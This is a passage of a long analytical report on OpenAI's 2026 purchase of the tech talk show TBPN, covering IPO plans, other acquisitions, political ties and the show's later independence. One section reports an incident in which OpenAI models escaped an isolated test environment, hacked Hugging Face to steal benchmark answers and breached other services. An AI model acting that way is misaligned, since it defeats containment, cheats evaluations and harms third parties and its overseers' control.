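OpenAI could easily afford TBPN, but it was also preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange, and potential investors had reason to ask why it wanted a talk show. Some commentators concluded that OpenAI had no settled strategy. Others thought it wanted a friendly outlet before the IPO, or saw the show as an extension of Chris Lehane's political work. These explanations overlap, and all of them depend heavily on other events at OpenAI in the first days of April.

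### OpenAI's position that week

In the week of the sale, OpenAI completed a deal to raise $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, its largest funding round by far. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Those three companies accounted for about 90 per cent of the money. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need and Amazon rents out computing power, so both could gain from OpenAI's growth even if its shares did badly. Amazon made $35 billion of its investment conditional on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. That gave OpenAI a strong reason to list its shares, beyond any money the IPO itself might raise.

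Employees and early investors in a private company can also sell their shares to other investors before an IPO, on the secondary market. The company receives none of the money, but the prices give an early indication of what investors will pay in the IPO. The day before the TBPN announcement, Parmar (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Falling Out of Favor With Secondary Buyers* that institutional investors wanted to sell about $600 million of OpenAI shares and could not find buyers. Her source was Ken Smythe, the founder of Next Round Capital, which arranges such sales. Buyers meanwhile had $2 billion in cash ready for shares in Anthropic.

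The unsold shares were bad news for OpenAI because the would-be sellers were hedge funds and venture capital firms, the sort of investors it would want as buyers in an IPO. However, the shares came to less than 0.1% of OpenAI's valuation, and the figure came from one firm. The $122 billion round does not offset this bad news, because most of that money came from a few very large companies with their own commercial reasons for supporting OpenAI, whereas a hedge fund buying secondhand shares mainly wants their price to rise.

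OpenAI had no firm date for the listing. The Information described the company as moving slowly towards an IPO late in 2026, and in another report that month it said that Altman and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, disagreed over the timing. In *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO*, Olson (2026) expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to go public in late 2026 or early 2027. She wrote that ChatGPT was losing consumers to Google's Gemini and that Anthropic was putting pressure on OpenAI's sales to businesses.

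OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit from Elon Musk, who co-founded the company before splitting from it. The case was heading for trial later in April, according to Daily AI News. A trial was likely to produce a lot of unwelcome testimony about Altman and the company's early years, which helps explain why OpenAI might have wanted friendlier coverage that spring. Simo and Lehane did not connect the lawsuit to the deal when they explained the purchase.

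### Side quests

The purchase looked odd mainly because Simo had urged staff in March to concentrate on core products such as ChatGPT and coding tools. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she wrote in a memo that the Financial Times quoted, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Media Expansion*.

OpenAI acted on the message by closing Sora. Stephanie Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company had earlier scaled back Instant Checkout, a ChatGPT shopping feature that Simo had doubted. Palazzolo called the TBPN deal one of the most unusual detours in OpenAI's history and found it striking that Simo was the one announcing it.

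News agencies included the contradiction in their basic coverage of the deal. Reuters' *OpenAI acquires technology talk show TBPN in surprise move* (2026) described OpenAI as competing with Anthropic for business customers. It called the deal surprising because OpenAI had given no sign of wanting to enter the news business and had just shelved Sora to concentrate on the lucrative market for AI coding tools.

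CNBC's *'Chasing vibes'* questioned OpenAI's acquisitions as a whole, saying in its headline that the company's acquisition strategy "gets more confusing with TBPN purchase". The phrase about vibes came from Daniel Newman, chief executive of the research firm Futurum Group. He told CNBC that OpenAI needed to "build things that give people a unique reason to pick ChatGPT", according to The Times of India's *Sam Altman's acquisition that has left many wondering what OpenAI wants*. But he also called the purchase a "fairly small bet for a lot of attention", according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Acquires TBPN, a Tech Talk Show, Amidst Narrative Shift Efforts*.

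CNBC had some stake in the matter because Coogan and Hays started TBPN to compete with it and other large outlets, according to Reuters. Newman's point doesn't depend on that. A talk show gives nobody a reason to prefer ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini, except perhaps a few viewers who like the hosts.

In a passage that John Gruber quoted on Daring Fireball, Ben Thompson compared OpenAI with Twitter, another company built around text, which he said "fell backwards into a huge market" and so never became a functional business. He listed OpenAI decisions that he found hard to reconcile. The company had treated advertising as bad until it became the plan, and it had hired many executives from Meta but launched ads that he considered low-effort. It had been Apple's partner until it brought in Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design, who was still doing projects for Ferrari. Thompson said that Anthropic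 was focusing on business customers and Google was catching up, then asked, "and the answer to that is to buy a podcast?"

Stratechery, Thompson's own newsletter, summarised his article by saying that the purchase made no sense, "which may be par for the course for OpenAI". Nearly all of Thompson's evidence concerns earlier decisions about advertising, hiring and devices, with TBPN as a final example. He makes a reasonable case that OpenAI kept changing its mind. But a company with confused plans can still make a sensible small purchase, so the case against buying TBPN needs other evidence.

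Platformonomics (2026), a weekly newsletter about the technology industry, made the same complaint as a joke. It filed the deal under "UnfocusedAI", beside a headline about the departure of the leaders of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, and added that media companies at least need little capital. It also said that OpenAI was losing its CEO of applications, its chief operating officer and its chief marketing officer. This was an overstatement for Simo, the CEO of applications, who had announced a medical leave of several weeks. Still, OpenAI's senior management was changing so quickly that the company was poorly placed to take on an unfamiliar kind of business.

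When Gold and Stelter asked Lehane whether TBPN was a new side quest, he dismissed the question, saying that OpenAI was focused on where it allocated its computing power and that "TBPN has nothing to do with compute." This is a good answer to the comparison with Sora, which had competed with OpenAI's other products for chips, but a weaker one to Simo's memo, in which she had warned staff about distraction. Executives' time is limited too, and the deal had already taken some of Simo's, while the show would now need some of Lehane's.

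Simo was involved in the purchase herself, so poor coordination probably doesn't explain it. Gold and Stelter reported that OpenAI had approached TBPN earlier in the year, so she may already have been negotiating when she wrote to staff. Most likely, she thought OpenAI's public relations had become so bad that fixing them was part of the main business. The Information's report that she acted after several public relations stumbles supports this. She may have been wrong, or TBPN may have been the wrong remedy, but neither would mean that she had forgotten her own advice.

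### What OpenAI had been buying

OpenAI's other acquisitions are a better test of whether it had a strategy. The table lists some of them from May 2025 to September 2026, with any prices that companies or reporters have given.

| Company | Date | What OpenAI wanted it for | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| io | May 2025 | AI devices designed by Jony Ive | About $6.5 billion |
| Statsig | September 2025 | Software for testing changes to products | $1.1 billion in shares |
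| Neptune | December 2025 | Tools for monitoring the training of AI models | – |
| Torch | January 2026 | Bringing together people's health records | – |
| Promptfoo | March 2026 | Testing AI systems for security flaws | – |
| TBPN | April 2026 | A live talk show and its staff's marketing skills | Reportedly low hundreds of millions |
| Ona | June 2026 | Secure cloud computing for the Codex coding agent | – |
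| Northslope | July 2026 | Helping large companies adopt AI | – |
| NextSlide | August 2026 | Making presentations in ChatGPT | – |
| Glass Imaging | September 2026 | AI for cameras | Reportedly more than $300 million |

The purchase of io was by far the largest of the acquisitions. Fortune (2025) put the price at almost $6.5 billion, and CNBC put it at $6.4 billion. Fortune said the goal was a new generation of AI devices by 2026. By either figure, OpenAI paid at least 20 times as much for io as it is likely to have paid for TBPN, so people worried about its spending had more reason to examine the device business than the talk show.

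Newman and others doubted that OpenAI had a plan because the companies it bought before April worked in fields ranging from medical records to security testing. But Statsig and Neptune made tools that OpenAI could use in its own work, and Torch and Promptfoo made things it could add to products it was already selling. Newman's test would rule out some ordinary purchases, such as software for training models, because customers never see it.

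Unlike OpenAI's other acquisitions, TBPN has no technology. Bloomberg noted that OpenAI had made most of its earlier purchases to recruit staff. When OpenAI buys a small software company, it can move the engineers to its own products and close the old one. According to the contract terms that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced, OpenAI may not discontinue TBPN, so the people it hired must still spend most of the working day on their previous job. OpenAI also gave up the show's advertising revenue, whereas a software company's customers usually keep paying or move to the buyer's product.

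The purchases after April look more orderly. Ona provides secure cloud computing, which OpenAI wanted for its coding agent, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Plans Ona Purchase to Transform Coding Agents* (2026). Dina (2026), in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*, described Northslope as the second purchase since May by OpenAI's deployment arm, which helps large companies use AI. NextSlide was about a year old when OpenAI bought it. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI buys NextSlide as it builds an office suite inside ChatGPT*, pointed out that its product would compete with PowerPoint, made by Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor.

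Those three fit Simo's instruction to concentrate on coding and business customers, but Glass Imaging fits less neatly. *OpenAI reportedly buys AI camera startup Glass Imaging for more than $300M* (Riley, 2026) described a company that makes AI for cameras, which would presumably be useful for Ive's devices. So OpenAI was buying for at least two lines of business, and by September most of its purchases belonged to one or the other. This counts against Thompson's suspicion that OpenAI had no overall plan, at least for the months after he wrote. It also makes TBPN look more isolated than it did in April, when some commentators expected it to be the first of several media purchases.

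### A friendly channel before a share sale

The day after the announcement, Fortune's technology editor, Oreskovic (2026), argued in *With an IPO on the horizon, OpenAI needs to own the narrative* that TBPN was closer to OpenAI's main business than it looked. He wrote that OpenAI was no longer the only important AI company, since Google and Anthropic were taking some of its market, and that demand for its shares was weakening. He added that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models had left OpenAI "looking like the bad guy". He concluded that OpenAI needed "a narrative reset, asap" if it meant to go public that year, and that the quickest way to control the narrative was to own the medium that carried it.

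TheWrap also found the timing striking, with an IPO planned for late 2026, but thought OpenAI was mainly buying the hosts' enthusiasm and their bond with viewers. Olson, without mentioning TBPN, called the period "the season of IPO prep" and thought that both OpenAI and Anthropic were timing their launches and announcements with a listing in mind.

There is good evidence for the circumstances Oreskovic described. Investors were losing interest in OpenAI's shares on at least one marketplace, Amazon had made $35 billion conditional on a listing or a milestone, and The Information had reported that Simo bought the show to repair the company's communications. Many of TBPN's viewers invest in technology companies or advise people who do. Hedge funds choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic were a more natural audience for the show than the voters Semafor and others had described as distrusting AI.

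The link between these facts and the purchase is inferred from timing. Simo's memo gave two reasons for the deal and neither was the IPO, while Lehane's published remarks were about explaining AI. Executives preparing a share sale would be unlikely to say they had bought a talk show to help with it, so their silence is weak evidence against a link. But OpenAI approached TBPN earlier in the year, so Parmar's 1 April report of trouble cannot have prompted the negotiations, though OpenAI might have noticed weakening demand before she wrote about it.

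OpenAI could plausibly justify buying TBPN to improve its reputation before the IPO, because even a small rise in the share price could cover the purchase. Suppose it paid $200 million for TBPN and sold $50 billion of new shares in the IPO. If better publicity raised the share price by 0.4 per cent, OpenAI would receive an extra $200 million for the same number of shares and recover the whole cost. Large technology stocks often move by more than that in a day, though, so nobody could detect an effect that small.

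Before buying a large stake in OpenAI, a fund will study the company's revenue, its losses and what it owes for computing power. A cheerful interview on TBPN is unlikely to change that analysis, particularly since OpenAI owns the show. It might have more influence on individual investors who buy a few shares because they like the company, but TBPN's audience was small and most of those investors had never heard of it. Clips on X could reach more of them.

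Oreskovic's argument implies that OpenAI would either break its promise of independence to control the narrative through TBPN, or rely on hosts who already told the story it wanted. He leaned towards the first possibility, writing that few people on social media believed the promise. If the second is right, OpenAI was paying for coverage it already had. Olson thought that everything depended on a new model code-named Spud. If she was right, a good product launch would help the IPO more than owning a talk show.

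### Lehane and political money

Putting TBPN under Lehane suggested a different, political purpose. Transformer had described the reporting line as a problem for the show's independence, and Malik had taken it as a sign that OpenAI wanted the show for a campaign. The case for a political motive rests on what else Lehane and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were doing.

Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that has backed candidates opposed to strict regulation of AI. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. By June the group and its affiliates had spent more than $18 million on campaign advertising. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that Lehane was among those who advised on setting up the group in 2025. People working in AI policy believed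 that he had chosen Josh Vlasto, one of the group's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor the group denied this when Transformer asked.

On 1 June OpenAI published a statement saying it did not direct the super PAC's activities or have visibility into its operations, and it describes Brockman's donation as personal. A spokesperson said Lehane had no current involvement. But a month earlier Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with the super PAC, had told Transformer by text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". The super PAC's spokesperson replied that neither the super PAC nor any of its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI.

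Leamer may have been speaking loosely and treating Brockman's money as OpenAI's. That would reconcile his messages with the denials, but it would also show that someone inside the operation saw little difference between the two sources of money. OpenAI employees were uneasy enough about the relationship to press Lehane on it at a tense meeting in May.

The journalist Taylor Lorenz had uncovered a campaign linked to Leading the Future that paid online influencers to spread anti-China messages, and in June Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X. Anyone who knew that people in this political network were willing to pay for support that looked spontaneous would have reason to be suspicious when Lehane took charge of a popular show on X.

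There is still no fact connecting the purchase to the suspected political motive. Transformer's investigation concerns the super PAC and does not mention TBPN, and OpenAI says it does not direct the people who ran the influencer campaign. TheWrap argued against a political motive because Coogan and Hays actively avoid politics. Hosts who never discuss elections are a poor choice for influencing one. TBPN's viewers are also unusually well informed, and there are fewer of them than there are people in a single congressional district. Even at $100 million, the show would have cost more than five times what Leading the Future and its affiliates had spent on campaign advertising by June.

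TBPN looks more useful for influencing the people who finance campaigns and lobby officials. Andreessen, one of the super PAC's largest donors, had been a guest. If founders and investors come to see a particular AI law as harmful, some of them can pay to oppose it. A show could encourage this without endorsing a candidate, by treating regulation as an obstacle to progress. It is plausible that TBPN could influence politics this way, but it was just as plausible before the sale.

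OpenAI's positions also changed within weeks, so it is difficult to say what political message the show was supposed to carry. In the spring the company supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. By June it had dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. Build American AI then endorsed SB 315, and Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act after spending millions to oppose its sponsor, Alex Bores, who had suggested that TBPN invite him on. A sceptic could take these parallel changes as a sign of coordination between OpenAI and the super PAC, but they do not show that either had a use for TBPN.

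The reporting line to Lehane makes a political motive worth considering but doesn't establish one, since he may have been chosen because he was available. Better evidence would be a message from his office asking for a segment on a bill, or a series of programmes that changed its stance on state laws as OpenAI did.

### Where the listing stood in December 2026

OpenAI did not go public in 2026. In June, shortly after Anthropic announced its own confidential filing, OpenAI confirmed that it had made one with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. This lets the regulator examine a company's draft documents before investors see them. Barmann (2026) reported in *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO* that the timing was still undecided. Two days later, PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026) described Altman's message to employees.

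The expected listing date then slipped. In August Friar told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) added that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue and that OpenAI's losses were widening. By 1 December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). A week later Brockman said that 2027 was "most likely", according to *OpenAI's 'leader in waiting' Greg Brockman on going public* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He also called OpenAI a "very simple business", which was nearly the opposite of Thompson's complaint in April.

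In September OpenAI also sought $30 billion in new private funding at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it had expected, EconoTimes reported, and OpenAI reduced the plan to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. The lower valuation was still 47 per cent above April's, but OpenAI had not completed the round.

The listing's delay into 2027 weakens Oreskovic's claim that OpenAI needed to change its image immediately, because the company had more time than he supposed. But executives buying a show in April could have expected a listing that autumn, so the delay does not refute him. There is also little sign that OpenAI changed investors' minds. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that demand for Anthropic's shares on the secondary market far exceeded demand for OpenAI's, much as Parmar had found the day before the TBPN announcement. OpenAI might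 have done even worse without the show, but nobody can check that.

News about OpenAI's revenue disturbed investors in the autumn. Reports in late September had put the company's annualised revenue at $68 billion. OpenAI told investors that the figure was about $50 billion, and when this came out on 8 October, shares of Nvidia, Oracle and other companies tied to AI fell. Goodwill from a talk show would not have closed this $18 billion gap. The higher figure had included gross revenue belonging to OpenAI's partners, a person familiar with the matter told CNBC, whose report Brown (2026) summarised in *Weekly Intel*.

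Events that year supported Thompson and Newman's views on OpenAI's competitive position more than their views on its acquisitions. Both had worried that the company was not giving customers enough reason to choose it, and by August Anthropic had higher revenue. The TBPN purchase was far too small to have caused that, and most of OpenAI's later acquisitions were aimed at the business customers it had been losing. OpenAI will have to publish audited accounts when it goes public, but a purchase of this size could easily be reported only as part of a larger total for acquisitions.

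## What TBPN and OpenAI did after the sale

By the summer of 2026, people could check the April predictions against several months of broadcasts. Coogan gave the fullest account of those months in an hour-long interview with Eric Newcomer, which Newcomer Pod published on 28 July. Coogan worked for OpenAI by then and had good reason to make the purchase look like a success. Newcomer was friendly and had been a guest on TBPN in June, but he asked about money, disclosure and Altman, and pressed Coogan when his answers were vague. Coogan's answers are most useful where other records, such as show notes and transcripts, can confirm them.

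### The return of advertising

In April Axios and others reported that TBPN would wind down its advertising business. The show dropped its sponsors, but only for about two months. Its notes for the episode of 2 April, the day of the sale, still listed them. On the podcast app Metacast, the notes for the 1 June episode list no sponsors, but those from 2 June onward list ten: Ramp, Public, Cisco, Console, CrowdStrike, Figma, MongoDB, the New York Stock Exchange, Railway and Shopify.

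This agrees with what Coogan told Newcomer, that about ten advertisers had returned, including Ramp. He also said the show was still profitable. Neither he nor OpenAI has published accounts, but the claim is believable for a company that had 11 employees in April. If each sponsor paid a hypothetical $2 million a year, ten would bring in $20 million, two-thirds of what TBPN had expected to earn in 2026.

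Newcomer asked whether OpenAI had originally not wanted advertising or the hosts had needed to make sure advertisers were comfortable. Coogan gave only the second explanation, saying the sale was a "plot twist" for the sponsors, who wanted to watch the show for a while before they believed it was independent. That does not fit well with the April reports that the advertising business was closing. Either OpenAI changed its plan, or reporters mistook a pause for a permanent end.

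Sponsors' money makes TBPN less dependent on OpenAI than people expected in April, when OpenAI looked likely to become its only source of income. But the new list has only ten sponsors, down from the 22 that TBPN published with its Sora interview in October 2025. Google's Gemini is missing, and none of the ten sells a chatbot that competes with ChatGPT, so the hosts no longer have a sponsor whose interests directly conflict with OpenAI's. Google may have declined to fund a competitor's show, or TBPN may not have asked it to.

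The show's old commercial conflicts of interest returned when the sponsors did. On 22 July a Ramp employee came on to discuss the company's new product for choosing between AI models. Harley Finkelstein of Shopify and Dylan Field of Figma were guests on consecutive days in early August. TBPN had always featured sponsors as guests, even before OpenAI bought it.

OpenAI itself also advertises on the show. Coogan said TBPN ran advertisements for Codex. Tubefilter was therefore partly right when it predicted in April that TBPN would become a loudspeaker for OpenAI, although viewers can recognise these segments as advertisements.

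### The hosts' other job

Coogan told Newcomer that after each broadcast, he and Hays were free to talk to anyone at OpenAI about marketing. They advised "as needed" on whatever marketing the company was paying for.

Shontell had suggested in April that Coogan and Hays might fill a gap in OpenAI's communications staff. Coogan described their role as closer to sales support. When Newcomer asked how the effort to make Altman sound more human was going, Coogan said it was not a priority and that he had not become an executive communications coach. He said he had mentioned on the day of the sale that he had known Altman for a long time only because working with Altman was an unpopular choice at the time.

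Coogan acknowledged that advice could reach Altman in another way. The hosts had discussed Steve Jobs as a model spokesman for the technology industry, and he said people inside OpenAI had read their post about it. He suggested that a chief executive discuss policy with politicians on programmes for people who follow policy, and the dangers of AI with researchers, because consumers mostly want to know what an app does. Newcomer pointed out that a clip from a specialist programme can reach everyone anyway. Coogan agreed and offered no real remedy except to keep going.

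Other members of TBPN's staff worked for OpenAI off the show. *On the Air with AI* (19 May), a livestream from the company's training site, OpenAI Academy, explained how TBPN is made. It featured Tyler Cosgrove, a co-host who also runs the show's engineering and builds tools for use across the organisation. The livestream took place within seven weeks of the sale and is the clearest confirmation, from a source other than Coogan, that Simo's plan to use the staff's talents elsewhere went ahead.

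### How the independence clause worked

Coogan told Newcomer that under the clause, OpenAI's people "can't tell us anything", so the hosts could do whatever they wanted. He gave no example of OpenAI objecting to a segment or of anyone invoking the clause. That could mean that nobody at OpenAI tried to interfere, or that the hosts did nothing to provoke interference.

Newcomer also asked whether investors and publicists complained to the hosts after segments they disliked. Coogan said complaints did not reach him very often, and he thought he was "protected" because a separate team handled bookings. If so, his colleagues would hear complaints before he did, so his experience is a poor guide to how much pressure the show receives.

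Coogan said the hosts often brought in someone from outside when they had to discuss OpenAI. He gave the example of Mike Isaac of the New York Times, who came on during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and said everyone knew Isaac was independent. The Times was suing OpenAI, which made Isaac a good choice by that standard.

The conversation, published as TBPN's *Inside the OpenAI vs. Elon Musk Courtroom* (2026), took place on 1 May, at the end of the first week of testimony, and lasted 38 minutes. Much of it was about attending the trial, including getting up at five to stand outside the Oakland courthouse for two hours, a spectator who fell asleep, and a judge who shouted at a woman for recording. The hosts also asked Isaac what he was eating. He was entertaining about all this, and he clearly explained why a jury makes such a case unpredictable.

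In TBPN's transcript, the hosts asked mostly about Musk. Coogan fairly summarised Musk's case as a claim to be protecting humanity and a simpler complaint that "you can't steal a charity". Isaac then said OpenAI's lawyers had answered that Musk knew about the company's plans, left in a huff and was suing because his own AI company had fallen behind. He also discussed his scoop that Musk had admitted on the stand to partly distilling OpenAI's models, meaning that his company had trained its own models on their output. Coogan was quite gentle about this and compared it to a car company taking a rival's car for a drive.

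Hays was tougher, asking how Musk could call a witness to testify about the dangers of AI while building the biggest computing cluster he could. Coogan doubted that keeping one lab a nonprofit would have prevented an AI race. Both points were reasonable and helped OpenAI. Neither host asked which evidence looked worst for Altman or Greg Brockman.

The timing partly explains this, because Musk and his witnesses had testified that week and OpenAI's executives had not. The episodes after Altman and Brockman testified would be a better test. Altman won the case later in May, according to Amanpour and Company's *What Did We Learn from the Elon Musk-Sam Altman Trial?* (2026), which again had Isaac as the guest.

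Inviting an outsider gives viewers an opinion that OpenAI does not pay for, but it does not give them the hosts' own reactions, which are the main reason people watch the first hour of TBPN. Hays did offer one opinion about the trial as a whole. He found it "kind of depressing" that the two sides were fighting when the public's view of AI was a bigger problem for the industry. That was also a problem for OpenAI and a reason it bought the show, but Hays had been saying similar things before he worked there.

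### The Hugging Face breach

In April PPC Land's *OpenAI buys TBPN, the tech show that never asked hard questions* warned that nobody could judge the promise of independence in advance, because TBPN's independence had never really been tested. It faced a severe test in July, when a group of OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the benchmark they were taking. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known attack that an autonomous AI system had designed and carried out successfully.

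Over the following weeks, OpenAI found that its agents had breached four other services. When reporters at the Capitol asked Altman whether there could be more, he answered, "There could be, yeah." Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) predicted that the company's handling of the hack would affect its share price at the IPO. OpenAI therefore had an unusually strong reason to want a friendly programme to say little about it.

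TBPN led with the Hugging Face hack on 22 July, both in the full broadcast, *HackingFace, White House $5B AI Science Bet, Travis Kalanick Joins* (2026), and in the half-hour edition that followed, *AI Agents Hack Hugging Face, White House Promotes Science’s Golden Age* (2026). The hosts returned to the story two weeks later. The title of that full episode didn't mention OpenAI, but the short edition was called *More Details on OpenAI-Hugging Face, SpaceX SPV Investors Get Rugged*. Staff who wanted to play down the story would have kept it out of the short edition, which is easier to watch and share.

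TBPN also covered OpenAI's other troubles. StationLM's *TBPN*, a list of episodes with machine-made summaries, includes two short editions from early August with Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI in their titles. It also includes episodes on subjects more flattering to OpenAI, such as "Astra Ends Math" on 3 August, about an OpenAI model that had solved open mathematical problems. The first guest listed that day was John Gruber, presumably the Daring Fireball writer who in April had mocked TBPN's promise of independence.

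These records show which subjects the hosts chose, but much less about their opinions on those subjects. According to StationLM's summary of the 22 July broadcast, the breach led to a debate about AI systems acting against their makers' intentions. The summary's explanation of what went wrong is that a model allowed to use hacking techniques in a test may apply that permission too widely. That is technically sensible, but it directs attention to the model's reasoning and away from OpenAI's decision to run the test without stronger containment. Because the summary is machine-made, it can't establish whether the hosts emphasised the model's reasoning or OpenAI's decision.

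That episode does not clearly show Coogan's practice of inviting an outsider. Its five listed guests were Veeral Patel of Ramp, Lin Qiao of Fireworks AI, Jason Fried, Travis Kalanick and Max Hodak. None of them represented Hugging Face, and according to the summary, four presented their own products or funding. One of the hosts may well have asked Qiao about the breach, since she runs an AI infrastructure company, but the three-hour programme also had time for a security researcher.

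The episodes do count against the cruder predictions from April. The hosts covered OpenAI's worst story of the summer, and they did not attack their employer's opponents. On 12 June, about three weeks after Musk lost to Altman in court, TBPN spent an hour and three-quarters celebrating the stock market listing of Musk's company SpaceX, including a segment called "Vindication for Elon Musk".

### Telling viewers who owns the show

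Newcomer doubted that TBPN reminded its audience often enough that OpenAI owned it. He put it to Coogan that the hosts did not mention this every time OpenAI came up, and Coogan agreed, though he said they had mentioned it on air. "What would you recommend?" Coogan asked. (The published transcript is machine-made and does not label the speakers, so who said what in this exchange has to be inferred from the conversation.)

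Newcomer brought up Casey Newton of Platformer, who discloses at the top of his columns that his partner works at Anthropic. Newcomer thought Newton's disclosures were excessive and that TBPN need not be so "self-flagellating", but he wondered why the hosts did not just put OpenAI's logo on the screen. Coogan said it was on the ticker. Newcomer replied that the ticker showed Codex, which did not stand out as something different. He was still unsure whether TBPN was making its ownership clear enough, though he partly withdrew the complaint by adding "but you're not journalism".

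Coogan said in his defence that the announcement had gone viral, so everybody already knew about the ownership. He said that when he did mention it, people told him they got it.

This fairly describes people who were on X in April, but it is less true of anyone who started watching later, and Coogan told Newcomer in the same interview that the show was growing. Somebody who finds a single clip may know nothing about the sale. During the 38-minute conversation with Isaac about a lawsuit against OpenAI, neither he nor the hosts said that OpenAI owned the programme. TBPN's standard episode description over the summer did not include this either, although it listed Altman among the people the show had interviewed.

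The Codex advertising could even add to the confusion, because a new viewer who sees Codex named alongside Ramp and Shopify will naturally conclude that OpenAI is another sponsor.

Newton's practice is also easier to follow than the conversation made it sound. He opens his column about the Hugging Face breach by saying that it is about AI, adds "My fiancé works at Anthropic", and links to a longer statement. Reading that aloud would take a few seconds. Coogan and Hays have a closer tie to OpenAI than Newton has to Anthropic, since they work for the company themselves, and "OpenAI owns this show" is only four words. Sherwood News prints a similar notice about its owner, Robinhood. TBPN could do the same without OpenAI's help, so the hosts can't blame the terms of the sale for the lack of a notice.

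### Guests from competing companies

The day after the sale, Neil Cybart wrote in Above Avalon that publicists across Silicon Valley had seen TBPN as a safe space "up until yesterday". Axios had also asked whether OpenAI's competitors would keep coming on the show.

Before the sale, TBPN hosted guests from both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. On 5 February, the two companies were promoting new models and arguing over Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements. Altman and Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, both appeared that day in TBPN's *Sam Altman on Codex 5.3 Launch, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas* (2026).

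In June Anthropic had another important launch, Claude Fable 5, and the hosts discussed it on two consecutive days. The titles of those two episodes name 15 guests, none of them a recognisable Anthropic employee. Two of the guests on 10 June had a stake in Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI. Bret Taylor chairs its board, and Vinod Khosla was an early investor. Both also run firms of their own and might have appeared regardless of their ties to OpenAI.

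The absence of Anthropic guests seems to go beyond that launch. Metacast and StationLM together list 23 full episodes from 1 to 18 June and from 30 July to 13 August. The guests include no well-known current employee of Anthropic, Google or Musk's AI company xAI. Meta may have had one guest, if the Connor Hayes who appeared in mid-June is the executive who runs its social network Threads. The lists don't give guests' employers, so some guests could be lesser-known employees of these companies.

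How surprising this is depends on how often people from Anthropic or Google appeared before the sale, and nobody appears to have published a count. If one of them used to appear in one episode out of 20, and nothing changed after the sale, there would be about a 31 per cent chance of going 23 episodes without one. If they used to appear in one episode out of five, the chance would be below 1 per cent. A researcher could count the earlier appearances in TBPN's archive, and could also check whether the same people were giving interviews elsewhere that summer.

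When Newcomer asked, Coogan said Musk had not been on the show either. Musk apparently never had been, so his absence can't be attributed to the purchase. If competitors did withdraw, most of the industry did not follow them. Alex Karp of Palantir and Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare appeared in June, and Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, appeared the day before Coogan spoke to Newcomer.

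### Audience and management

News of the sale brought TBPN some followers. Net Influencer's *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN to expand AI communications strategy* put its YouTube subscribers at 58,000, and Garbage Day also put the number below 60,000. By 8 April, Michigan Public reported 74,000. Its following on X rose less, from around 330,000 to 345,000.

There is no good evidence about how TBPN's audience changed after the sale. In June, Television Academy put the regular daily audience at 70,000, the same round number TBPN had used in April. In July, Coogan said "all the metrics are good" but gave no figures. Futrelle's fear that Musk would limit the show's reach on X also remains unconfirmed, although Coogan said TBPN now had big audiences on other platforms.

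Coogan said TBPN had no absolute mandate to increase its views, because sponsors pay to be on every episode rather than by the view. He most wanted to protect the first hour, in which he and Hays simply talk, and he summed up the aim as "don't let it die". That should please viewers who feared OpenAI would ruin the programme. It fits less well with the theory that TBPN would improve the public's opinion of AI, or with Lehane's hope of ever bigger audiences.

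OpenAI's money had not yet removed the practical difficulties of travelling, which Abruscato had given as a reason for selling. The show did broadcast from a Palantir conference in June, but Coogan told Newcomer that events such as Davos were very hard to produce, that somebody still had to justify the cost, and that viewers might prefer the studio.

OpenAI's management changed more than TBPN's did. When Simo began her medical leave in April, Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) noted that OpenAI was losing a prominent voice at a pivotal moment for its public messaging. In July she gave up her post to focus on her health but stayed on as an adviser, according to Fortune's *OpenAI swaps chief revenue officer amid executive departures* (2026).

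In August Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left after less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, and the heads of ethics and safety announced their departures in the same week. No change in TBPN's reporting line to Lehane has been reported. But the executive who had wanted the show no longer ran anything at OpenAI, and Dresser's successor, Dali Rajic, took over responsibility for the business customers that the hosts' marketing was supposed to win. People who did not choose to buy TBPN will therefore decide whether it was worth the money.

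The table compares the main April predictions with events up to mid-August.

| Prediction in April | What happened | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| TBPN would wind down its advertising business (Wall Street Journal) | Sponsors disappeared for two months, then ten were back from 2 June | Strong: the show's notes agree with Coogan |
| The sale would finish the show (Mowshowitz) | The same hosts kept the name, the daily schedule and the long format | Strong on survival, weak on quality |
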